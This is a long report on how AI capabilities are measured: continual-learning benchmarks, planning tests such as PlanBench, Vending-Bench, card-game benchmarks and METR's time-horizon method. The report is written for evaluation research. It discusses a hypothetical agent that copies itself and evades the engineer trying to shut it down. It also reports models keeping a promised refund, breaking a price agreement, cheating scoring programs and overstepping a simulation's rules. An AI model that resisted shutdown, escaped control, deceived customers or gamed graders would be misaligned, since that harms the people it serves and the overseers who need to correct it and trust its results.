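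Patel still thinks current models can't learn a job as people do, but he no longer concludes from this that transformative AI must be far off. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, offers many problems with quickly measurable results, so AI can speed it up without first learning on the job like a human. That research could then produce AI that does learn on the job. Kokotajlo made a similar argument to Patel in 2025.

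The successes in mathematics also weaken a stronger version of the sceptical case. In April the venture capital firm a16z argued that genuine discovery, "like novel mathematics", requires models that can update their weights after deployment. By autumn, AI was making many such discoveries, although no system had yet learned to edit Patel's videos.

### Measuring the gain over a fresh copy

The best way to tell whether a system is learning over a series of tasks is to compare it with a fresh copy that attempts each task without any memory of the others. Scores alone are not enough, because a rising score may mean that the later tasks were easier, and a high score may mean that the system was good from the start.

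*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison in six fields, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. The agent may query the database up to 15 times per question and scores higher the fewer queries it uses, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and reformats columns, making part of what the agent has learned false.

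The result is a normalised gain:

gain = (score with memory − score of fresh copy) / (maximum score − score of fresh copy)

If a fresh copy averages 0.40 out of 1 and the experienced system averages 0.55, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent. The best system achieved about that much.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
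| Claude Code, with summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is true of the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 did as well as the full history at the same price, and most of the gains have margins of error between three and nine points. More worryingly for anyone who relies on notes, systems often kept using early, wrong conclusions after feedback had contradicted them. Learning also varied by field. The top system improved at sales forecasting by the third task but learned almost nothing from a series of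 medical studies in which misleading correlations were common.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three models through 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and healthcare. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise a "skill", a file of reusable instructions. Memory helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, or 13 if failed outputs count. To test whether the skill files were responsible, they also ran two of the models in three fields with the history and feedback but no skill files. Averaged over those six combinations, fresh copies without memory scored 0.465, agents with history and feedback scored 0.569, and agents that also wrote skill files scored 0.568.

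Some of this improvement may be shallow. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32 to 86 per cent on questions that require an exact answer, perhaps partly because it had learned which answer format the grader accepted. Testing a third group of agents that received only examples of accepted formats would show how much of the gain came from learning the format.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is the most realistic of the three but the hardest to interpret. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each. In one series, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes missing from an old processor design, and later needs that list to test the chip, patch it and warn customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the series.

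The main experiment has no fresh copy for comparison, so these figures may reflect hard assignments rather than poor learning. The reported gain of 5.3 percentage points is a typical system's improvement from feedback and a second attempt at the same assignment. The marking is also strict. Each assignment has about 27 requirements, and a system that misses one fails that assignment and every later one in the series. A system with an independent 97 per cent chance of meeting each requirement would pass only 44 per cent of the assignments it attempted. To separate learning from difficulty, testers could start a fresh agent at the fourth assignment with the earlier files, which the benchmark allows.

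None of the three experiments updated the weights, so they measure only learning through context and notes. A test of a system that does update its weights would also have to repeat some old tasks at the end to see what the system had forgotten.

### Danger without learning on the job

A system may be dangerous without learning after deployment, and Carlsmith's conditions for a dangerous system accordingly don't include it. A video editor is valuable partly because of what he has learned about one client over six months. But the database agent that wants to avoid a shutdown only has until Monday, and everything it finds out about the company's machines by then may fit into its context. If it starts a copy of itself, it can hand over its notes and history, so the copy would know at once what a new employee would take weeks to learn.

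Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training models on human feedback, argues in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that humans would have very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, developers could teach a system in advance whatever it would otherwise have to learn at work. The lack of lasting learning would then be a reason to doubt that AI will soon replace most employees, but it would be weak evidence that AI is safe.

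Holding on to outdated beliefs would still handicap a system in a struggle that lasted for months. Defenders change passwords, move backups and learn from each attack, so a system that doesn't update its beliefs will make mistakes that they can notice. Notes are also a weakness, because an engineer who finds the files can read, correct or delete them, which she can't do with a lesson stored in the weights.

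Learning in the weights would also undermine the tests for every other ability. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging model. Clymer and colleagues require an inability to last as long as the system is in use, which nobody could establish before release for a model that changes every day. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. He also worries that users could deliberately teach such a model something malicious, which it might then carry into its work for everyone else.

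## Testing for flexible planning

A system that has learned how an unfamiliar place works still has to decide what to do there, and to decide again when something goes wrong. Researchers in automated planning, a field of AI much older than language models, state such problems precisely enough for a computer to check the answers. But most of their tests end once the system has written a plan, before anything can go wrong. Tests that continue past that point are newer and messier, and on some of them even the best models still do much worse than skilled people.

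### A problem with three blocks

A planning problem has four parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes)
- s₀, the starting state
- G, the set of states that satisfy the goal

Let γ(s, a) be the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. It exists only if s meets the action's preconditions. A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ, which leads through the states

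sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for i = 1, …, n

The plan is valid if all these states exist and the last one, sₙ, belongs to G.

The standard teaching example is a table with a few blocks on it. A robot arm moves one block at a time, either to the table or onto another block. It cannot move a block that has something on top of it, or put a block on one that is already covered.

```
Start        Goal

              A
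C             B
A  B          C
```

A valid plan is to move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. An invalid plan is to move C to the table, A onto B, and B onto C. The last move is impossible because A is on top of B. A planner makes this mistake if it handles "A on B" first without considering that this blocks "B on C".

Suppose the arm has made the first two moves of the valid plan, and somebody knocks B off C onto the table. The remaining move, A onto B, is still possible, so the arm will carry it out without an error message. But the plan will have failed, because B will be on the table instead of on C. To reach the goal, the system has to detect that B has moved and put it back on C before moving A.

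Producing a plan, checking it, carrying it out and revising it are therefore separate abilities. A very simple program can check a thousand-step plan that it could never have found. A person can plan a day in Rome well and still fail to follow the plan by getting on the wrong bus. *ACPBench* (2024) divides the reasoning behind plans further, into seven tasks such as deciding whether an action is possible in a given state. After training on these tasks, a model with only 8 billion parameters did about as well as large ones, so a good score on one part of planning may only reflect training for that part.

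### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

When language models began to write plausible plans, it was unclear how they did it. Valmeekam (2022) objected in *PlanBench* that most claims about their planning rested on common-sense tasks, where a model might just be retrieving what it had read. PlanBench instead uses problems like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. It includes tasks on checking and revising plans, but its best-known results are for planning how to stack blocks.

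These stacking problems have at most five blocks. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and five in 501 (ten can be arranged in nearly 59 million). An ordinary search program can examine all 501 arrangements almost instantly, so the size of the problem doesn't explain a model's failure at five blocks.

A second version of the test, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the words but keeps the preconditions and effects of each action. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and "stack" becomes "overcome". A system that works only from the stated rules should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on having read about blocks will do worse on the renamed version.

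In tests by Valmeekam's group at Arizona State University, GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent of the ordinary stacking problems and almost none of the renamed ones. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved about 98 per cent of the ordinary problems and 53 per cent of the renamed ones, so it still did much better when the words were familiar.

### The retrieval objection

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads that group, argued that language models do not construct plans. He said they do "approximate retrieval", putting together text that resembles plans in their training data without working out whether each step will be possible after the earlier ones. A model's plan for a wedding looks convincing because the Internet is full of wedding plans and because the people who use the plan quietly fix its gaps. Kambhampati recommended letting models propose plans and having separate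 programs check them. He and his colleagues treated o1 as a new kind of system, but they pointed out that it did worse when the terms in a problem were renamed and that it solved only about a quarter of stacking problems with up to 20 blocks.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested the objection on much harder problems. They generated 360 new ones, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition. The stacking problems have up to 477 blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas the hardest in PlanBench need 16. Each model received a formal description of the actions, the starting state and the goal, with two worked examples from other domains. It then had to write the whole plan without using any tools, and a program checked every step. For the renamed version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with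 a random string.

| System | Solved of 360, ordinary names | Solved of 360, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (search program) | 234 | 234 |

The planner Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 planning competition, performs the same whatever names a problem uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, solved slightly more problems than Scorpion Maidu when the names were ordinary words and slightly fewer when they were random strings. Switching to random strings reduced the number of problems Gemini solved by 6 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-5 and 100 per cent for GPT-4.1. Several stronger generations of models have been released since.

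The totals make Gemini look a little better than it is, because its lead of 11 problems comes entirely from two domains with repetitive solutions. In those domains, making sandwiches for children and tightening nuts with spanners, Gemini solved 89 of 90 problems and the search program solved 53. In the other six domains combined, the search program is ahead by 181 to 156. It also runs on a single processor core and often finishes in seconds, while the language models need expensive hardware and many times more energy.

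Gemini does not seem to have relied mainly on retrieval. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a puzzle from its structure alone, even with random strings for names, but only in four of the eight domains, including block stacking. If its success had depended mostly on recognition, renaming should have hurt much more in the other four. Instead, the number of solved problems fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it did not.

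That is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Kambhampati's claim, because a model cannot look up a plan of several hundred steps for a problem that somebody has just generated at random. A weaker form is still plausible, in which models retrieve *methods* and then apply them carefully. With blocks, Gemini often used a textbook strategy of putting everything on the table and building the goal from scratch, even when part of a tower was already right. People also rely on known methods, and doing so is a limitation only where no known method works well. Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out, may be such a case. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems and the search program solved 22, so the puzzle is difficult for both.

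The dispute matters less for judging danger than it did in 2022. An agent with access to a computer can run a planning program like Scorpion Maidu, or write its own, and check the result with another program. This is close to what Kambhampati recommended, and it lets a model plan reliably wherever it can describe the problem formally. But he and his critics were arguing about worlds in which every action has the stated effect and nobody else touches the blocks. An agent that has to deal with suppliers or security staff has no complete list of actions to give such a program.

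### A year of selling drinks and snacks

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can pursue one goal through thousands of small decisions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and some customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

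In the first version, from 2025, models assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, then sent someone to stock the machine with goods that were not there. After misreading a delivery in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its business had failed and declared it closed, which the simulation did not allow. Acting on that belief, it tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI when the charges continued. Andon Labs found that such breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context filling up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

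Later models earned more. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, GPT-5.2 finished the year with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. The human baselines for comparison are poor. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) gives a human baseline of $844 for the first version, which models had already beaten in 2025. For the second version, Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or about $63,000 in the year. Opus 4.6 finished with about an eighth of that. The $844 is too low because it came from a beginner, and the $63,000 may be too high because it was calculated rather than achieved by a player. The test still lacks a proper baseline from several people who had time to practise.

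The final balance is also a poor guide to how an agent planned. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". It had certainly not forgotten its goal. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that, in a version with competing machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Sol may have intended to undercut them from the start, or it may have forgotten the agreement. These are opposite results for a test of planning, and a tester could distinguish them only by reading the agent's notes and reasoning. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in that competition, $11,182.

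Agents can also lose track of their goal when people interrupt them. When OpenAI announced its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, it admitted that earlier models sometimes mistook a message meant to steer them for a new goal, and forgot the original request or its restrictions. OpenAI says Astra does not do this. A tester can check this by adding a small request halfway through a long task and seeing which of the original instructions the agent still follows at the end.

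### Long games that people also play

Card games give a fairer comparison with people, because people can play them under nearly the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a fairly obscure game in which the player explores a wilderness and discovers up to 21 objectives. The player has to revise the plan almost every round, because cards come up at random and animals get in the way. Agents play the opening section ten times, keeping notes, and are scored on the better of their last two attempts. One attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours.

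At the launch in July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that the best models scored far below an expert who had achieved 20 objectives. Much of the gap came from "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. The published figures fit a simple formula for a deck of 24 cards, in which every round uses up one card plus the fatigue:

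rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and so gets 15 rounds, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round and got fewer than eight rounds. They went straight for their objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that were wearing them down.

The agents also tended to reuse the same type of deck. Players choose a deck before each attempt, and the choice can double the highest possible score. A sensible player with eight or more practice attempts would try many decks, but agents used their favourite type in at least half of theirs, and some used nothing else. An outside audit of the benchmark found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they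 gained only two to three and a half objectives, so knowing what a good plan looks like was evidently not enough for them to play well. A more detailed guide with explicit steps later helped more.

That summer Epoch AI recruited 15 people, paid them $30 an hour and let them practise for up to 60 hours. It offered a bonus for scoring 10 or more, which it described as "better than AI". Thirteen finished, and the best achieved all 21 objectives.

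The description was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the researcher's publications, reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players skip the travel and fatigue that the test is supposed to measure. The ban is reasonable for a test of all-round play, but Astra's discovery is more interesting to anyone worried about dangerous systems, because other models had used the card without seeing what it could do. A plan to avoid a shutdown might well depend on an overlooked shortcut like this.

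Agents have also begun to improve with practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to get substantially better over ten attempts. The comparison with people is rough because the baselines differ. Epoch AI measures an agent's gain over a separate run with only two attempts, both of which count. It measures a person's gain over their own first two attempts, which did not count, so people may have taken more risks in them.

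Mistakes have more severe consequences in *Slay the Spire*. The player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower, and a single lost fight ends the run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98 per cent of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17 per cent at the hardest. The best model at the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol, wins 20 per cent, while top players win an estimated 85 per cent. If a run consists of many equally dangerous stages, these last two win rates imply that Sol is about ten times as likely as a top player to lose at each stage. At the basic difficulty a player can recover from a bad choice, so win rates there hide most of this difference.

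The models' training data includes a great deal of text about *Slay the Spire*, so Epoch AI also tested them on its 2026 sequel. Astra won 35 per cent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95 per cent for top players. That setting is easier than the original's hardest. Prior exposure to text about the game therefore cannot explain all of Astra's success.

As with Go, a program can master *Slay the Spire* and nothing else. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine that won 90 of 100 runs with one character at the hardest difficulty. It had practised on about 13.8 million games and examines up to 262,000 positions before each move. Astra plays much worse, but it also plays *Earthborne Rangers* and writes down its unfinished plans in ARC-AGI-3's games.

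### Building a test of revision

None of these tests was designed to isolate the moment when a plan fails. A tester can do that by interfering at a known point and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. In the three-block example, the tester might wait until B is on C and only the move of A onto B remains:

| What the tester changes | Result of the remaining move | Right response |
|---|---|---|
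| Nothing | Goal reached | Carry on |
| Puts an extra block on the table | Goal reached | Carry on |
| Moves B from C to the table | Move works, goal missed | Put B on C, then A on B |
| Moves B from C onto A | Move impossible | Put B on C, then A on B |

Moving B onto A is the easy case, because the arm reports an error. Moving B to the table tests whether the system checks the blocks without an error to prompt it. Adding the harmless extra block identifies systems that replan after every surprise, since they would seem flexible if the tester only used harmful changes.

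The tester should change the rules as well as the objects. In *Earthborne Rangers*, Epoch AI could ban the powerful card after the fifth attempt instead of before the first, to see how long agents keep building decks around it. The tester should also run every problem with the names replaced and read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the original.

The length of test tasks needs to vary because small error rates are hard to detect in short ones. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, will complete a 16-step plan 85 per cent of the time but a 100-step plan only 37 per cent. If the success rate falls more slowly than that, the system is probably correcting some of its mistakes. The length of the tasks agents can finish in practice is a separate measurement, usually given in hours of human work.

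Finally, the record should show where each recovery broke down:

P(recovers) = P(notices) × P(good new plan | notices) × P(carries it out | good new plan)

Suppose an agent recovers from 60 per cent of the disruptions. It may notice 70 per cent of them, find a good new plan in 95 per cent of those cases and carry out 90 per cent of these plans. It would then gain a great deal from noticing more disruptions and very little from planning better. The tester should count how many steps the agent takes before it notices a disruption, and ask it from time to time how far it has got. Comparing its answers with the simulation's log would show whether it believes deliveries have arrived when they haven't.

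Noticing that a plan has failed matters more in the database example than in any of these games, because the engineer is trying to make the agent's plan fail and has no reason to let an error message appear. She could let the agent start its copy on a machine she has disconnected from the network. An agent that only reacts to errors would carry on as though it had escaped.

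## Measuring the length of task a system can finish

An agent can make a good plan and still fail at the fiftieth step, so planning tests don't show how much work it can complete on its own. The most widely used measure of this is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Task length is the working time a skilled person needs, however long the AI takes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week.

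The measure is appealing partly because people who have never seen the tasks can make sense of hours, but not of a benchmark score of 60 per cent. Its statistics resemble those of large examinations, which use *item-response theory* to estimate pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. METR also expresses an AI's ability in human working time, which those examinations don't do for pupils.

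### How METR calculates it

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long.
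3. It adjusts the agent's harness on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

The curve is a logistic one. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, then

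ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. For a given slope β, a more capable agent has a higher α. The slope determines how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50 per cent horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero. A chance of 80 per cent means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore shorter by 1.386/β doublings:

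80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter by 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings, or a factor of about 5, which makes it about 8 hours.

Other curves could pass through the same point. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and compares it with a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time. An agent would follow that curve if it ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. For the agent with a 40-hour horizon, the two curves give these chances of success:

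| Human time | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Same risk in every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 23% | 6% |

On the puzzles, both curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons. The paper uses the logistic curve as a convenient summary and doesn't claim that it describes how a model's reasoning breaks down. But for a month-long task, one curve gives the agent almost four times the chance of success that the other does.

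The agent is also less dependable than its 40-hour horizon suggests, because on the logistic curve it is 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If a mistake in the instructions makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent scores 99 per cent.

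### What a 50 per cent chance means here

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks close to its time horizon. METR reports this for GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every attempt, it would fail six attempts out of six on only one task in 64.

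Other models behave similarly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In 83 per cent of cases, an AI's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent predicted by a standard curve that treats runs as independent. So a 50 per cent success rate at a given task length mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly chance variation between runs.

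An agent that cannot do a necessary step will often keep failing however many times it tries, which limits the danger. But an agent that can do the step will probably succeed on its first attempt, and its horizon doesn't show which is the case.

### Why the two horizons can move apart

In METR's original method each agent has its own slope, so an agent can get better at long tasks without becoming equally more reliable at short ones. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's first figures for two OpenAI models, from which the slopes follow:

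| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.56 |

The 50 per cent horizon grew by about half and the 80 per cent horizon by only a quarter. In a more extreme case, an agent's 50 per cent horizon could rise from 40 to 80 hours while its 80 per cent horizon stayed at 8 hours, if its slope flattened from 0.6 to 0.42. The agent would have learned to do some very long tasks but would still fail a fifth of the eight-hour ones.

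Someone who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it should look at the 80 per cent figure or higher, but the 50 per cent figure or lower is more relevant for someone worried about what an agent could do at all.

But a gap like the one between o3 and GPT-5 may be mostly noise. If all agents share one slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for all of them. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, a shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did. METR says the long-run trends of the two horizons are very similar.

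### The record from 2025 to 2026

METR's first results showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat at or the scoring contained errors. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The *doubling time*, the time in which the horizon doubles, depends on both the set and the starting year:

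| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the long-run figure for the new set of tasks still uses their earlier scores. Progress from 2023 onwards looks faster on the new tasks, partly because the same models scored differently on them. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, which makes the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

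Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She puts more weight on a simpler count. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the set with an estimated length of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

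The next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out on 20 November, after METR had added much longer tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

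These results fit the February measurement fairly well. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate, and Astra appeared about seven months after Opus 4.6. But the fit proves little, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that its real horizon could have been 66 hours, in which case there was no growth.

The headline figures also do not show that progress sped up during 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, which matches the January estimate for models since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between January's estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The change from METR's March 2025 figure of seven months to about four had already happened, and it came largely from giving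 the early models less influence on the trend.

### Too few long tasks, and too few people timed on them

To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50 per cent, a tester needs tasks on both sides of that point. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do most of the longest ones, the set is close to saturation and has hardly any tasks left to show where the model's ability ends, so the upper end of the confidence interval rises sharply.

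Adding long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. METR typically uses about four human attempts per task, so timing a 40-hour task takes around 160 hours, and some of the people will fail. In January METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. Across all 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian counted only 29 per cent that lacked a usable measured time. According to Faisal, most of the times in the November set are estimates. A result of "a working week" therefore depends heavily on how long experts think a person would need, and nobody has much practice at estimating that accurately.

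Measured times leave out everyone who failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR's professionals start each task without the background an employee would have, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who does similar work every day. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much such errors matter. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent.

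The doubling time is so stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the trend keeps its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task, however, changes the doubling time. Going from a horizon of 1 hour to one of 40 takes 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at 3.6 months each. If the short times are right but the 40-hour tasks really take 20 hours, there were only 4.3 doublings in those 19 months, and the doubling time is 4.4 months. Such an error is quite possible, since METR measured most of the short tasks but estimated most of the long ones. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would be another such error and which METR's public data cannot rule out.

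The harness, the software that runs the agent, may also affect the level of the estimates. When METR changed harnesses, it tested several models on the original tasks with both the old and the new one. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, though both changes are well within the margins of error.

### Difficulty does not rise evenly with time

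METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log₂ t with a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, as long as it never falls:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

In a more elaborate version, they also let each task's difficulty vary around the curve and accounted for how related tasks tend to be easy or hard together. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from curves fitted to the other four. Both versions did better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures.

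The curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

This finding mainly affects estimates for earlier models, especially those from the period of GPT-4 with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, all the curves nearly coincide. A sceptic can fairly argue that part of the early growth took little improvement, but the finding doesn't make the 12-hour estimate much smaller.

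This is mainly a warning about the longest tasks. The data end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it levels off again, a small improvement in AI would produce a large jump in the horizon, and if it rises steeply, real progress would hardly show. Until somebody plots difficulty against time for tasks of 40 hours and more, the steady doubling at that length may reflect the choice of tasks as much as the progress of AI.

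Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an overall ability score, which has no units. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the improved horizons do. So the chart may be a good record of how able the systems were, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

### Whether very long tasks exist

METR counts work as one long task only if what to do next depends on what has happened so far. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Cotra argues that tasks with this kind of dependence become rare as they get longer. People can't usefully share the work of fixing one failing test, but a team can write a design for a month's programming and divide it up, and teams nearly always do this with projects that take years. She suggests that a mathematician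 struggling for a year with one conjecture might be an exception.

If large projects are collections of smaller ones, agents with a horizon of 80 hours could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some would plan and hand out the pieces, and others would do them. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But she points out that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, when their measured horizons were far shorter, though those jobs came with unusually precise specifications.

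An agent with a one-week horizon may therefore still be able to carry out some tasks that would take a person a year. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed instead measuring the calendar time that a large team would need. This would exclude the extra time a project takes when only one person works on it, but timing teams would be even harder than timing individuals.

### Which abilities the horizon measures

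The time horizon best measures how well a system plans and carries out its plan. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem, and an agent can hardly finish that without revising its plan. But the score depends only on the final result, so an agent that plans well gets the same credit as one that plans badly and recovers. The horizon therefore cannot replace a test that disrupts the plan at a known point.

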